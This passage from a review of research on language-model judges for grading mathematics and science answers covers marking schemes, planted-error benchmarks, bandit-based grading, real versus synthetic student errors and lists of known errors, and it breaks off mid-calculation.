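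The judge also has to choose the reference that matches the answer's approach before marking it. If it instead marks the answer against every reference and keeps the highest mark, each comparison gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. With five references and an independent 3% chance of a false acceptance on each, the overall chance is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

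Feng and colleagues use a different rule in their grader, FactForm. It accepts a match with a reference unless the answer contains a serious factual error, and otherwise consults a note drawn from Wikipedia. A model finds and writes the note from the question alone, so the student's answer can't influence the evidence. On 384 newly labelled answers, FactForm withheld 8% of the credit from correct answers, while the best judge that had only the references withheld 20%. But FactForm also gave wrong answers more credit, 7% compared with 3%. The references-only judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset's references had accepted, so the extra check is worthwhile mainly when the references are incomplete.

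In mathematics, the equivalent would be to compare solutions that take a familiar approach with the reference, and check the others step by step without it. The comparison would have to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, or Ana's invalid solution would pass. Grading an unfamiliar approach would depend on the judge's own mathematical ability, where blind judges make many of their mistakes, so these solutions are good candidates for human review. None of these studies compares the remedies on a set of valid alternative proofs, and such a test would be more useful than another average over ordinary answers.

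### Marks attached to sample answers

Physics essays have even more acceptable answers than proofs. Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges the human markers' guidance, a list of course content and ideas that an essay might include. The judging committee's error fell only from 13.4 marks out of 100 without the guidance to 12.9 with it. Its rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.088 without the guidance and −0.044 with it, and neither differs clearly from zero. Because the human markers barely agreed with each other, we can't tell from these results whether the guidance failed to help or the human grades were too noisy to show an improvement.

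Adding five sample essays with their marks cut the error sharply but didn't improve the ranking. The samples ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but their marks ranged only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20. A marker who gave every essay 13 without reading it would usually be close to the average human mark. With the samples, the judges came closer to marking this way. The standard deviation of their marks fell from 9.8 to 4.3 out of 100, below the human markers' 6.1.

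Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this pull by giving judges one sample answer at a time. They used general writing and reasoning tasks marked from 1 to 5, and had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write and check samples that deserved each mark from 1 to 4. With these samples, three of the five judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models) tended to give marks close to the sample's mark. A sample worth 5 did not have this effect. It generally gave the best agreement with human marks, and it made DeepSeek-V3, which otherwise gave 5 to more than half of all answers, give that mark less often.

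The experiment varied the sample's quality and mark together, so it can't show which of them influenced the judges. Attaching different marks to the same text would separate the two. Li and colleagues recommend using a full-mark reference in either case. For a mathematics question, that means showing the judge a complete solution and leaving partial credit to the marking scheme. If the only sample were Ben's half-finished answer, marked "2 out of 4", the judge might drift towards giving everyone 2, though neither study tested this on mathematics.

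## Tests of whether judges notice plausible but wrong reasoning

A planted-error test puts errors in the answer being marked and leaves the reference solution unchanged, whereas the Durham researchers falsified the reference. Researchers alter chosen steps in a correct solution and check whether the judge finds the errors and deducts the right number of marks. In the usual solution to √(x+6) = x, they could delete the line explaining why −2 fails and keep the conclusion x = 3. The answer would still read smoothly and end correctly, but it should lose a mark under the 4-mark scheme. Because the researchers know where the error is, they can tell from the judge's comments whether it missed the error or found it but deducted too little.

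The type of error inserted into a solution determines what the test can detect. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses 720 solutions in five versions each. One version has a single wrong number in the middle but still reaches the correct answer, so a judge that reads only the last line would pass it. Another replaces the correct final value everywhere it occurs, so the working consistently supports a wrong answer. Each set also includes an unedited copy, which exposes a judge that rejects everything.

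Researchers can also make the faulty reasoning more persuasive. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) takes incorrect formal proofs and adds comments that defend the reasoning as if it were sound. It also includes long wrong proofs that use many techniques, to test whether length and sophistication influence a judge.

### Damaged olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues built the most complete test of this kind, Trojan-Bench, from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). To make each flawed solution, they drew a target grade from 0 to 7 at random and put errors in the parts of the reference solution that earn the corresponding points in the marking scheme. Across 48 solutions, they planted 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Two experts with access to the marking scheme and reference solutions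 then graded each solution independently and agreed on a final grade.

A second set has 200 solutions to problems from four competitions, written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model received a target score for every item in the grading scheme and wrote each solution to match. It then graded and revised each one until two consecutive checks agreed with the target or it had used five rounds. When experts graded a sample of 50, their marks were within one point of the target about 83% of the time.

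The table shows how ten judges did on the 48 expert-graded solutions, using each judge's most common mark over 16 runs. "Full" means the judge had both the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Judge | Weighted kappa: full | Weighted kappa: blind | Mean absolute error: full | Mean absolute error: blind | Bias: full | Bias: blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.27 | 1.58 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
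| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 1.85 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.38 | 2.10 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.44 | 1.60 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 1.63 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.81 | 1.63 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.17 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.23 | 1.65 | +1.81 | −0.31 |
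| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 1.79 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 2.40 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

No judge reached 0.70, however its runs were combined, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. Averaging the 16 marks gave the best results, 0.69 with full context and 0.53 blind. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between judges mean little.

Context improved how judges ranked the answers more than it improved the accuracy of their marks. Averaged over the 14 judges that worked both with and without context, the linear correlation with the experts' marks rose from 0.39 to 0.50, while the mean absolute error stayed at about 2 points. ProofBench found nearly the reverse for o3.

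In ProofBench, the documents corrected o3's over-marking, but here the average judge went from under-marking by 0.51 when blind to over-marking by 1.48 with full context. (One appendix reverses the signs of these biases, but the paper's result tables and case studies agree on the direction given here.) The judges probably over-marked because a damaged copy of the reference solution still matches the reference almost everywhere, so comparing the two makes the copy look good. In ProofBench, by contrast, many of the weak proofs had little in common with the reference.

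### Judges that did worse with the marking scheme

Four of the ten judges in the table agreed less with the experts when given the documents. The drop is large for three of them, but for GPT-5 mini it is small and doesn't appear in every set of runs. Ospanov and colleagues examined the solutions on which Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5 changed their marks the most, so these cases are extreme by design.

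In a problem about sharing a circle of cupcakes, the correct proof defines a graph that links people to suitable groups of cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a different partner from another. A damaged solution linked people to individual cupcakes instead, and the experts gave it 0. Without the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini gave it an average of 0.75 because the later argument relied on the wrong graph. With the scheme, the model again called the definition incorrect and withheld the points for it, but gave partial credit for Hall's theorem and the next step, even though it noted that both depended on the wrong definition. The average mark it gave rose to 5.62.

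Kimi K2.5 graded another damaged solution to this problem. When grading blind, it listed six major faults, including a misunderstanding of the graph, and gave an average grade of 0.69. With the scheme, it called the same construction "a viable reformulation" and gave 7 in all 16 runs. The expert grade was again 0.

Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker judges use the marking scheme as a list of things to look for. As in ProofBench, a bad proof can look right because it contains the expected theorem names and steps. Marking item by item also encourages the judge to treat each step separately, even though an early error may have made the later ones worthless.

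The item-by-item format can't fully explain the over-marking. Under the ProofBench prompt, judges give one overall score, yet Kimi K2.5 still over-marked by 2.21 points, compared with 2.15 under the itemised prompt. The results for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Pro also changed little between prompts. But judges using the ProofBench prompt must still award points by checkpoint, so neither prompt tests a judge that has the scheme and grades the proof as a whole.

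The problem isn't limited to small models either. Ospanov and colleagues count Kimi K2.5 among the smaller judges, although it is one of the larger open models. They also report that stronger judges take an early error into account when marking later items, but one of their cases contradicts this. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the wrong graph in a solution to the cupcake problem that deserved 0, then gave full credit for the two items that depended on the graph. Its average mark was 5.25.

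### Errors built from the marking scheme

The scheme also raised the judges' agreement with one another more than their agreement with the experts. Across the 14 judges, the average correlation between pairs rose by 0.20, from 0.44 to 0.64, while their correlation with the experts rose by 0.11. Someone who gives several judges the same scheme and takes their agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore be too confident, since the judges may all be matching the same phrases.

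On the synthetic solutions, by contrast, correlation with the target grades rose by 0.21, while correlation between judges rose by only 0.09. The target grades came directly from the scheme, so a judge that follows the scheme closely will tend to reproduce them.

The design appears circular because Ospanov and colleagues chose the errors by looking at what the grading scheme rewards, and then tested whether the scheme helps judges find them. The example in their error-planting prompt uses a problem about the digits of nᵏ. Under the scheme, a proof can't earn the last point unless it shows that nᵏ has at most k digits. The damaged solution leaves out that fact and earns 6 out of 7. A judge with the scheme only has to look for that fact, while a judge without it must notice that the proof checks k digits without ruling out others, and decide to deduct a point for the omission.

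Context therefore probably helps more in Trojan-Bench than it would with errors that the scheme's author didn't foresee. The judges' failure to reach 0.70 is more worrying because they knew from the scheme where to look. The random number changes in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* avoid the circularity, but they cover only one kind of mistake. A better test of context would have one team plant varied errors without seeing the scheme and another team grade the results. Trojan-Bench also can't show how context affects the grading of alternative solutions such as Cleo's, because the undamaged parts of its solutions follow the reference.

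Planted errors have something in common with natural ones. Ospanov and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on the synthetic solutions, after removing any overlap with ProofBench, and its weighted kappa on ProofBench with full context rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Its bias also fell from +1.11 to +0.15, so stricter marking may be much of what it learned.

The damaged solutions were also much harder to grade than ordinary model-written proofs. Before training, the same model had a weighted kappa of 0.02 on the 48 USAMO solutions. Part of the difference may come from the spread of grades, which affects kappa. But matching a proof to the scheme is also most misleading when the proof is nearly correct and has a serious fault.

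### Arguing for every possible grade

Repeating the grading did little to correct these mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in all 16 runs to 38 of the 48 solutions, so a majority vote repeated its usual error. Ospanov and colleagues therefore designed MABGrader, which makes the judge consider grades it would not have chosen.

The model first writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model, under a different prompt, then rates how fair one of these cases is on a scale of 1 to 5, which the program converts to a reward between 0 and 1. It rates each case once and then spends its remaining ratings on the more promising or less tested grades. A rule for multi-armed bandits, a family of problems named after slot machines, decides which case to rate next. It picks the grade g with the highest value of

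μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where μ_g is the average reward for that grade so far, N_g is the number of ratings it has had, t is the round, and c controls how much the program explores. Ospanov and colleagues use c = 0.25 and 16 ratings. In round 10, a grade with one rating gets a bonus of 0.54 and a grade with two gets 0.38. The less tested grade is then next in line unless its average reward is lower by more than 0.16.

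This table compares MABGrader with the most common of 16 ordinary marks, both with full context:

| Judge | Weighted kappa: ordinary | Weighted kappa: MABGrader | Bias: ordinary | Bias: MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

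The method helped the judges that had been marking too generously and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not. Kimi K2.5 lost nearly all its bias but still agreed poorly with the experts, so marking less generously did not make it much better at telling good proofs from bad ones. The researchers chose c using the same 48 solutions, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

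Most of the improvement comes from arguing for each grade. Without the bandit rule, Qwen3.5-27B rated all eight cases five times each and reached 0.56, almost the same as the full method. The rule mainly reduces the number of ratings, from 40 to 16.

In one example, MABGrader reached the right mark for a questionable reason. The experts reduced a solution's grade to 5 because they considered an indexing error serious. Ordinary grading by Gemini 3 Pro gave 7 in every run, and the output of one run described the error as "a minor typographical error". Under MABGrader, the case for 7 again treated it as a slip, while the case for 5 treated it as a critical gap. Both cases got the top rating, and the program broke the tie by choosing the lower grade, although the main description of the method specifies random tie-breaking. The judge had identified the error, but its ratings didn't establish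 how serious it was. Choosing the lower grade in a tie will often make a lenient judge more accurate, but it would make an already strict judge less accurate.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

A test doesn't need planted errors if strong models make plausible ones on their own. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed judges two models' answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct. The judges had no reference solution.

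The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model was right. When only the generally stronger model was correct, the best judge's accuracy was sometimes close to 100%. When only the weaker model was correct, judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. They suggest that stronger models write more convincingly.

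These predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Their accuracy has to be compared with that of always guessing the most common verdict, and a style can predict a verdict without causing it. When a weak model solves a problem that a strong one gets wrong, whatever misled the strong model may also mislead the judge. Rewriting the weaker model's correct answers in the stronger model's style would help separate these explanations. All the judges were open models from 2024. An answer key would have settled most of these cases.

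*QEDBENCH* includes an abstract algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human markers gave the supposed proofs 0, but judges rewarded them. In another problem, about the cheapest way to connect a network, only one direction of an "if and only if" claim is true, as some solvers pointed out. DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged the student's insight in one such answer but gave it 0.75 out of 1 because "the prompt likely expected a proof of the equivalence". A judge can therefore recognise that an answer is right and still deduct marks because the question seemed to call for a different one.

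### Real students and synthetic students

*RealMath-Eval* tests judges on errors that students made in real examinations. It contains 224 answers from high-school assessments in September and October 2025, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions and sequences. The researchers converted the handwriting to text, translated it into English, and removed answers in which transcription errors might affect the grade. Seven language models, most of them small, then wrote another 224 answers to the same problems while role-playing as a high-school student. Human experts graded both sets.

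Four judges marked all the answers using a reference solution that had running totals beside its steps. The mean squared error in the table averages the squared gaps between the judge's and the expert's marks, so large errors count heavily.

| Judge | Mean squared error: students | Mean squared error: synthetic | Exact agreement: students | Exact agreement: synthetic | Off by 2 or more: students | Off by 2 or more: synthetic |
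|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker regraded 50 of the students' answers and gave 82% of them the same mark as the first marker. The mean squared error was 0.18 and no two marks differed by 2 or more, so ambiguity in the marking scheme doesn't explain the judges' errors. However, the study had no blind condition, so it can't show how much worse the judges would have done without the reference and scheme.

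Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 marks on 64 of the students' answers. A model suggested a cause for each disagreement and human reviewers corrected the labels:

- In 26 cases, the judge and expert disagreed about how heavily to penalise a mistake, often because the judge gave credit for work that followed from it.
- In 20 cases, the disagreement was about logical rigour, such as a missing condition or an incomplete list of cases.
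- In 18 cases, it was about skipped steps, undefined variables or unusual presentation.

None of the 64 fell into the researchers' category for alternative methods. That is mildly reassuring for students like Cleo, but the study doesn't report how many students used such methods. The judge could also be too generous when crediting alternative methods. One student wrote an incomplete derivation for the first part of a sequence problem and left the second part blank. Gemini 3 Pro called the fragment "a valid alternative method" and gave it 7 out of 14, while the expert gave it 1.

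The largest gap between the model's and the expert's scores among the printed examples came from error carried forward. In a trigonometry question, students had to simplify a function f(x), find f(0), the period of f and where f increases, and then prove an inequality. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the mistake a "Major Error", but gave full credit for f(0) and the period and partial credit for the later steps. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum on the required interval as the right one. It gave 11 out of 14, while the expert gave 2 points for the first part and nothing for the rest.

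The judge's mark is understandable, because the mistake doesn't change f(0), where both expressions are zero, and some examination boards would credit later work that follows correctly from an error. But the running totals give credit only up to the first error. The judge handled the mathematics correctly but applied a more generous rule than the scheme allowed. The prompt's instructions to give partial credit and to value understanding over formatting may have encouraged this.

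### How students' errors differ from models' errors

The researchers think that judges struggle with students' answers because students make more varied mistakes than models do. To measure this, they collected 278 passages that lost marks in students' answers and 328 from the synthetic answers, and used a model to turn each passage into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The average distance between neighbouring points was 0.176 for students and 0.114 for models. The models' errors also formed tighter, better separated groups, which suggests that the models kept making the same few mistakes.

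They then used Qwen3-8B to measure how predictable each step was. At the point just before each step, they took the highest probability the model gave to any piece of text in that step. The average was 0.11 for the students' answers and 0.33 for the synthetic ones. Two other models gave similar results.

Some of the difference in variety came from how the comparison was set up. Sixteen students answered each problem, but only seven models wrote the 16 synthetic answers, each writing more than one, and several of the models belong to the same family. When the researchers removed the Qwen models, the students' errors were still more varied, but by much less. The distance between neighbouring synthetic errors rose from 65% to 85% of the distance between students' errors, or to 91% when a different model measured the distances.

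This also doesn't show that variety causes bad marking, because the researchers don't report whether the judges did worse on the individual answers with the least predictable steps. They did rule out untidy writing as a simpler explanation. They took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least 2 marks and rewrote them in a standard textbook style without changing the mathematics. Gemini still misjudged 89% of them by at least 2 marks. Another possible explanation is that students leave more unsaid, so the judge more often has to decide whether to penalize an omission.

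A judge's accuracy on model-written answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy in a classroom. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of serious errors more than doubled.

### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A marking scheme helps judges most with finding a missing step, because it lists the step. In ProofBench, having a reference solution and a marking scheme also helped o3 find a false inequality that it had missed without them. Judges find it harder to decide how much of the remaining work an error invalidates, and those given both documents often got this wrong even after finding the error.

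In another sequence problem from *RealMath-Eval*, a student had to find the value of t that makes a whole sequence geometric, but tested only the first three terms. The student later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro noticed both faults, deducted 1 point for the incomplete proof and 3 for the second part, and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

The researchers tried several ways to improve Gemini 3 Pro's marking of the students' work. With the original prompt, 28.7% of its marks were off by 2 or more. The share rose to 34.8% when the model had to verify every step before marking, to 33.9% when it was told to continue unclear reasoning in the student's direction, and to 31.2% with a vote among several model calls. Adding one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer to the same problem, each with its grading, reduced the share only to 26.0%.

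None of these changes specified how much credit to deduct for a particular error. More checking is unlikely to help when the judge has already found the mistake, and two sample answers may not include the mistake in the answer it is marking. In the trigonometry question, the scheme could have stated that an answer that simplifies f(x) wrongly gets no credit for the inequality. The judge had already found that error but misjudged how much credit to give, and such a rule would have addressed that decision.

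## Lists of known errors: how they are made and what they add

An entry in an error list can describe a mistake to look for and set how many points to deduct for it. The judge that gave 11 out of 14 to the trigonometry answer had already found the error, so it needed only the deduction. Whether an entry includes a deduction depends on the entry's form.

| Form | Possible entry for √(x+6) = x |
|---|---|
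| Deduction | "Gives −2 as a solution: take off 1 mark." |
| Cap on the total | "Gives −2 as a solution: no more than 2 marks in total." |
| Statement that earns nothing | "'6 = 3 × 2, so x = 3' earns no marks for the roots or the answer." |
| Described misconception | "Some students believe that every root of the squared equation also solves the original." |
| Example with its mark | Ben's full answer, followed by "2 out of 4" |

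A deduction suits a judge that starts from full marks, in which case Ben, who kept both roots, would get 3. If the judge adds up checkpoints instead, Ben has already missed two of them because of this mistake, so the deduction would count it twice and leave him with 1. With the cap, he gets 2 under either method.

Caps matter most when an early mistake ruins what follows. Gemini 3 Pro had identified the graph in the cupcake proof as wrong, but in the output that Ospanov and colleagues print, it excused the fault on a later item as an "initial setup error". A cap of 0 for that graph would have required the judge only to identify the fault, which it had already done. But a cap can also override error carried forward, the rule that gives credit for correct work after a mistake. Dan factorised wrongly and then worked correctly, and a cap of 1 for wrong roots would cut his mark from 3 to 1.

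The entry about 3 × 2 covers Ana's error and lets her keep the mark for squaring, as a careful expert might. The entry is narrow, though, so a judge could miss the same wrong step if it were worded differently. The described misconception covers more variants but doesn't specify how many marks to deduct. An example shows both the mistake and the deduction, but it could bias the judge towards giving other answers similar marks.

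Any of these entries may also need exceptions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, one prompt lets the judge deduct a point if the statement a model proved contradicts the original problem, then adds six prohibitions. For example, the judge must not deduct for a mistake in the proof or for a difference between the two statements that isn't a contradiction. For the square-root question, a similar line could read "ignore this entry if the method cannot produce false roots", which would protect Cleo.

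### Catalogues of pupils' subtraction errors

Researchers were studying pupils' arithmetic errors by the 1920s. In 1978, Brown and Burton's program BUGGY made descriptions of these errors precise enough for a computer to test. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, explains that a "bug" is a small change to the correct procedure that reproduces a pupil's wrong answers digit for digit. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 45 for 52 − 17.

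Pupils with another bug always borrow from the leftmost column. They get 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. But they get 65 − 19 right, because in a two-column problem the leftmost column is the correct one to borrow from. A test with only two-column problems would never reveal the bug.

Orey (1987) reports in *Error Patterns* that the library for Debuggy, BUGGY's successor, came from 1,325 pupils' answers to a 15-question test. It held 110 single bugs and 20 combinations. VanLehn counts 76 bugs observed in subtraction, 68 in adding fractions, and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

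It is less clear how much of pupils' behaviour these lists explained. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, thought their catalogue was converging, since it accounted for "a substantial number" of errors and few new bugs were turning up. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, estimated that Debuggy and similar programs could not diagnose about 50% of children. This doesn't contradict the convergence, because researchers can run out of new bugs to find while many pupils still make errors that follow no fixed rule.

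Some of those errors are slips, such as 7 − 3 = 5, which experts make too. Others come from pupils who change their method, sometimes in the middle of a test. VanLehn, quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, attributes these changes to a stable but incomplete procedure. For example, a pupil who never learned to borrow from a zero gets stuck there and improvises, perhaps differently on the next question. Such changes may account for only part of the gap, because Orey cites a study in which just 2 of 51 test papers showed a change of procedure.

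The programs also received only final answers. The researchers in that study had found the pupils' crossings-out and borrowing marks crucial but could not give them to a computer at the time. A language model can read the working, so the 50% figure is a reason for caution about catalogues, but it isn't an estimate for a modern error list.

Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an "ad hoc" theory. It could explain an error only as a combination of bugs already on the list. In their later theory, they instead remove steps from the correct procedure and work out how a pupil might patch the gap, with rules that exclude patches too absurd for any pupil to try.

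The same idea can improve an entry for the square-root question. A student who doesn't know that squaring can add roots might keep −2, drop it because "answers are usually positive", or choose the larger root. An entry that describes this gap in knowledge, instead of the answer −2, covers all three cases and not just the first.

### Lists from students' answers

A teacher can compile a list of errors from old exam scripts or from the wrong options that students choose in multiple-choice tests. The options are easier to count, but they miss some of the students' reasoning. For *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) removed the options from three questions about energy and momentum and had more than 1,100 university students write explanations. GPT-4o marked the explanations and sorted the wrong ones into a few categories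 for each question.

One question compares the speeds of a wooden block and a steel block after a bullet hits each. The most common error, in 34% of all responses, was misapplying the type of collision, which none of the original multiple-choice options represented. One student argued that momentum is not conserved when the bullet enters the wood, but still concluded correctly that the steel block moves faster. This student would probably have been marked correct on the multiple-choice version, as Ana would be with an answer key. A list built from wrong options is therefore likely to leave out this sort of error.

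The categories are less well supported than GPT-4o's judgments of which responses were correct. A human grader checked 231 responses and agreed well with those judgments (Cohen's kappa between 0.65 and 0.89, depending on the question), but Savage and Rebello report no such check of the categories. Many categories are also too broad to use for marking. For example, "Misapplying Momentum Principle" doesn't specify what the student wrote or how many marks the error should lose.

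### Misconceptions written by a model

Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, used GPT-4o to propose misconceptions that might lead students to the most common wrong answer on a quiz question. They used online biomedical courses with 3,802 enrolments and picked the quiz topics that stayed among the hardest across several cohorts. For each question, they gave the model the question itself, the correct answer with its explanation, the most common wrong answer, and the lecture transcript. They did this for 140 questions, at a total cost of about one dollar.

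One immunology question was about a cancer treatment in which antibodies block a signal that inhibits T cells, a type of immune cell. Students often chose vaccination with tumour antigens instead. GPT-4o suggested that they were confusing stimulating T cells directly with removing the inhibitory signal.

Two experts rated the results for 48 questions, giving 45 "Excellent", 3 "Good" and none "Poor". Both were co-authors, and each rated one subject alone, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. They also judged whether a student could plausibly hold each misconception, but nobody asked the students whether they did. On the three questions rated "Good", the expert suspected that some students had not read the instructions properly, while the model had looked for a conceptual cause. The ratings therefore support using a model to draft entries, but they don't show what share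 of students' errors the entries would cover.

GPT-4o was also given the most popular wrong answer. A teacher with a new question doesn't have that information and must rely on the model to guess it. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested a similar situation on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options and responses from at least 50 students. When a model saw all the options and chose a wrong one, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

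Agreement fell to between 39% and 44% when the models assessed each option's text without seeing the others. This task is closer to the teacher's problem but still easier, because a person had already written the wrong answers. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models wrote mathematically valid wrong options but often failed to anticipate common student errors.

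All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one might predict students better if asked to. But the result fits the finding in *RealMath-Eval* that students' errors are more varied than models' errors. A list of a model's mistakes will probably cover other models' answers better than students' answers.

### Rules made from the judge's own confusions

The list can also start from the judge's mistakes. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, begin with an expert's marking scheme and a set of answers that people have already graded. Their program, CARO, then repeats this loop:

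1. The judge marks a batch of answers, and the program counts each kind of confusion, such as answers worth 2 that received 3.
2. For each of the four most common confusions, a model reads some examples with the judge's reasoning. It compares them with answers that the judge marked correctly but with little confidence, and diagnoses the cause.
3. The model writes two or three new rules for each confusion. It also sees the other confusions, so that it can avoid making them worse.
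4. The program tests each set of rules separately, along with a combined version, and keeps four prompts for the next round. A prompt gets a bonus if it addresses a confusion that the prompts already chosen do not.

Each new batch favours answers similar to those that were hardest for the judge. After six rounds, the program picks the prompt with the highest Cohen's kappa on a separate set of answers.

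GPT-4o-mini did the marking and wrote the rules. The table compares CARO with the expert's scheme alone and with GradeOpt, an earlier method that writes rules from a mixture of errors.

| Answers | Accuracy: scheme | Accuracy: GradeOpt | Accuracy: CARO | Kappa: scheme | Kappa: GradeOpt | Kappa: CARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Teachers' knowledge of mathematics teaching | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
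| Elementary science | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

CARO's gains over the expert's scheme are large. Its lead over GradeOpt is less certain on any single task, since the physics test set had only about 50 answers, but CARO had the higher kappa on 23 of the 24 tasks. On some tasks, accuracy overstates how well CARO did. For one physics criterion, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.90 while kappa stayed at about zero, as would happen if the judge gave almost every answer the more common verdict.

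Chu and colleagues report that the best final prompt came from rules for a single confusion 93% of the time and from combined rules 7% of the time. They conclude that combining rules dilutes them. But the program tried up to four single-confusion versions for every combined one, so a single-confusion version would have won most of the time by chance alone.

One elementary science question shows how a new rule can create the opposite error. Pupils explain how a falcon sees a pigeon. The correct steps are that light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two of these steps is worth 2, and an answer with no accurate step is worth 1. At first the judge scored 24 answers as 1 instead of 2 because it penalised the missing steps. CARO added a rule that any correct element earns a 2. Those errors fell to 4, but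 9 answers worth 1 now received a 2. CARO then added a rule that vague remarks about "seeing" don't count as a step, which cut the new errors to 5 without bringing back the old ones. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55 over the whole process.

A teacher who adds an entry after one bad mark could cause the same swing, and would notice it only by re-marking other answers. CARO re-marks them automatically, but it needs graded answers to the same question. It used about 200 of the 252 physics answers to write and select the rules. Getting that many graded answers is practical for a question a school sets every year, but much less so for a new one.

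### Evidence for the list by itself

I found no experiment in mathematics or science that adds or removes only the error list. CARO's rules mix warnings about errors with clarifications of what each mark means. The olympiad marking schemes in ProofBench listed arguments that earn no credit and point deductions for errors, but the judges received either the whole scheme or none of it.

The nearest evidence comes from computer science. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with two human graders for every script. The full prompt contained a rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the marks, and the researchers removed parts of it one at a time. For Gemini Flash-Lite, an inexpensive judge, removing the reference solution raised the mean absolute error by about 0.8 points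 out of 35 and shifted the model from under-marking by 1.78 points to over-marking by 3.30. Removing either the guidelines or the breakdown changed the error by at most 0.12 points.

This suggests that extra written guidance adds little on average for a judge that already has a rubric and a reference solution. It is weak evidence about error lists, because the rest of the prompt may have repeated much of what the researchers removed. The guidance could also help on the few scripts that contain a particular error without changing the average much. Even the value of the reference solution varied, as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did 3.12 points better without it on this exam but slightly worse without it on a second exam from another course.

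The same study has stronger evidence about how to word a penalty. The researchers added three sentences before the prompt, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With all three, 14 of 17 open models had errors of at least 8 points out of 35. That one sentence, combined with a harsh opening line, made two of the three models tested give almost everyone zero. In two runs that the researchers read by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers graded zero had comments that listed partial credit. The stronger commercial models were less affected. For example, GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

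On the second exam, seven of the 17 models improved with the harsh wording because they had been giving marks that were too high, much as strict wording had helped the generous judges in ProofBench. An error list could improve the average in the same way, so an experiment would also need to report the marks for correct answers.

These results support writing entries that each name one specific mistake and state the size of its penalty. For example, "Keeps −2: no more than 2 marks" lets the judge give partial credit, whereas "no credit for answers with false roots" contradicts the checkpoints.

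### How many errors a list must cover

Without a direct experiment, some invented numbers can show what the benefit depends on. Suppose that a list covers 60% of the errors in a class's answers, and that the judge finds 90% of listed errors and 50% of unlisted ones. Overall it finds

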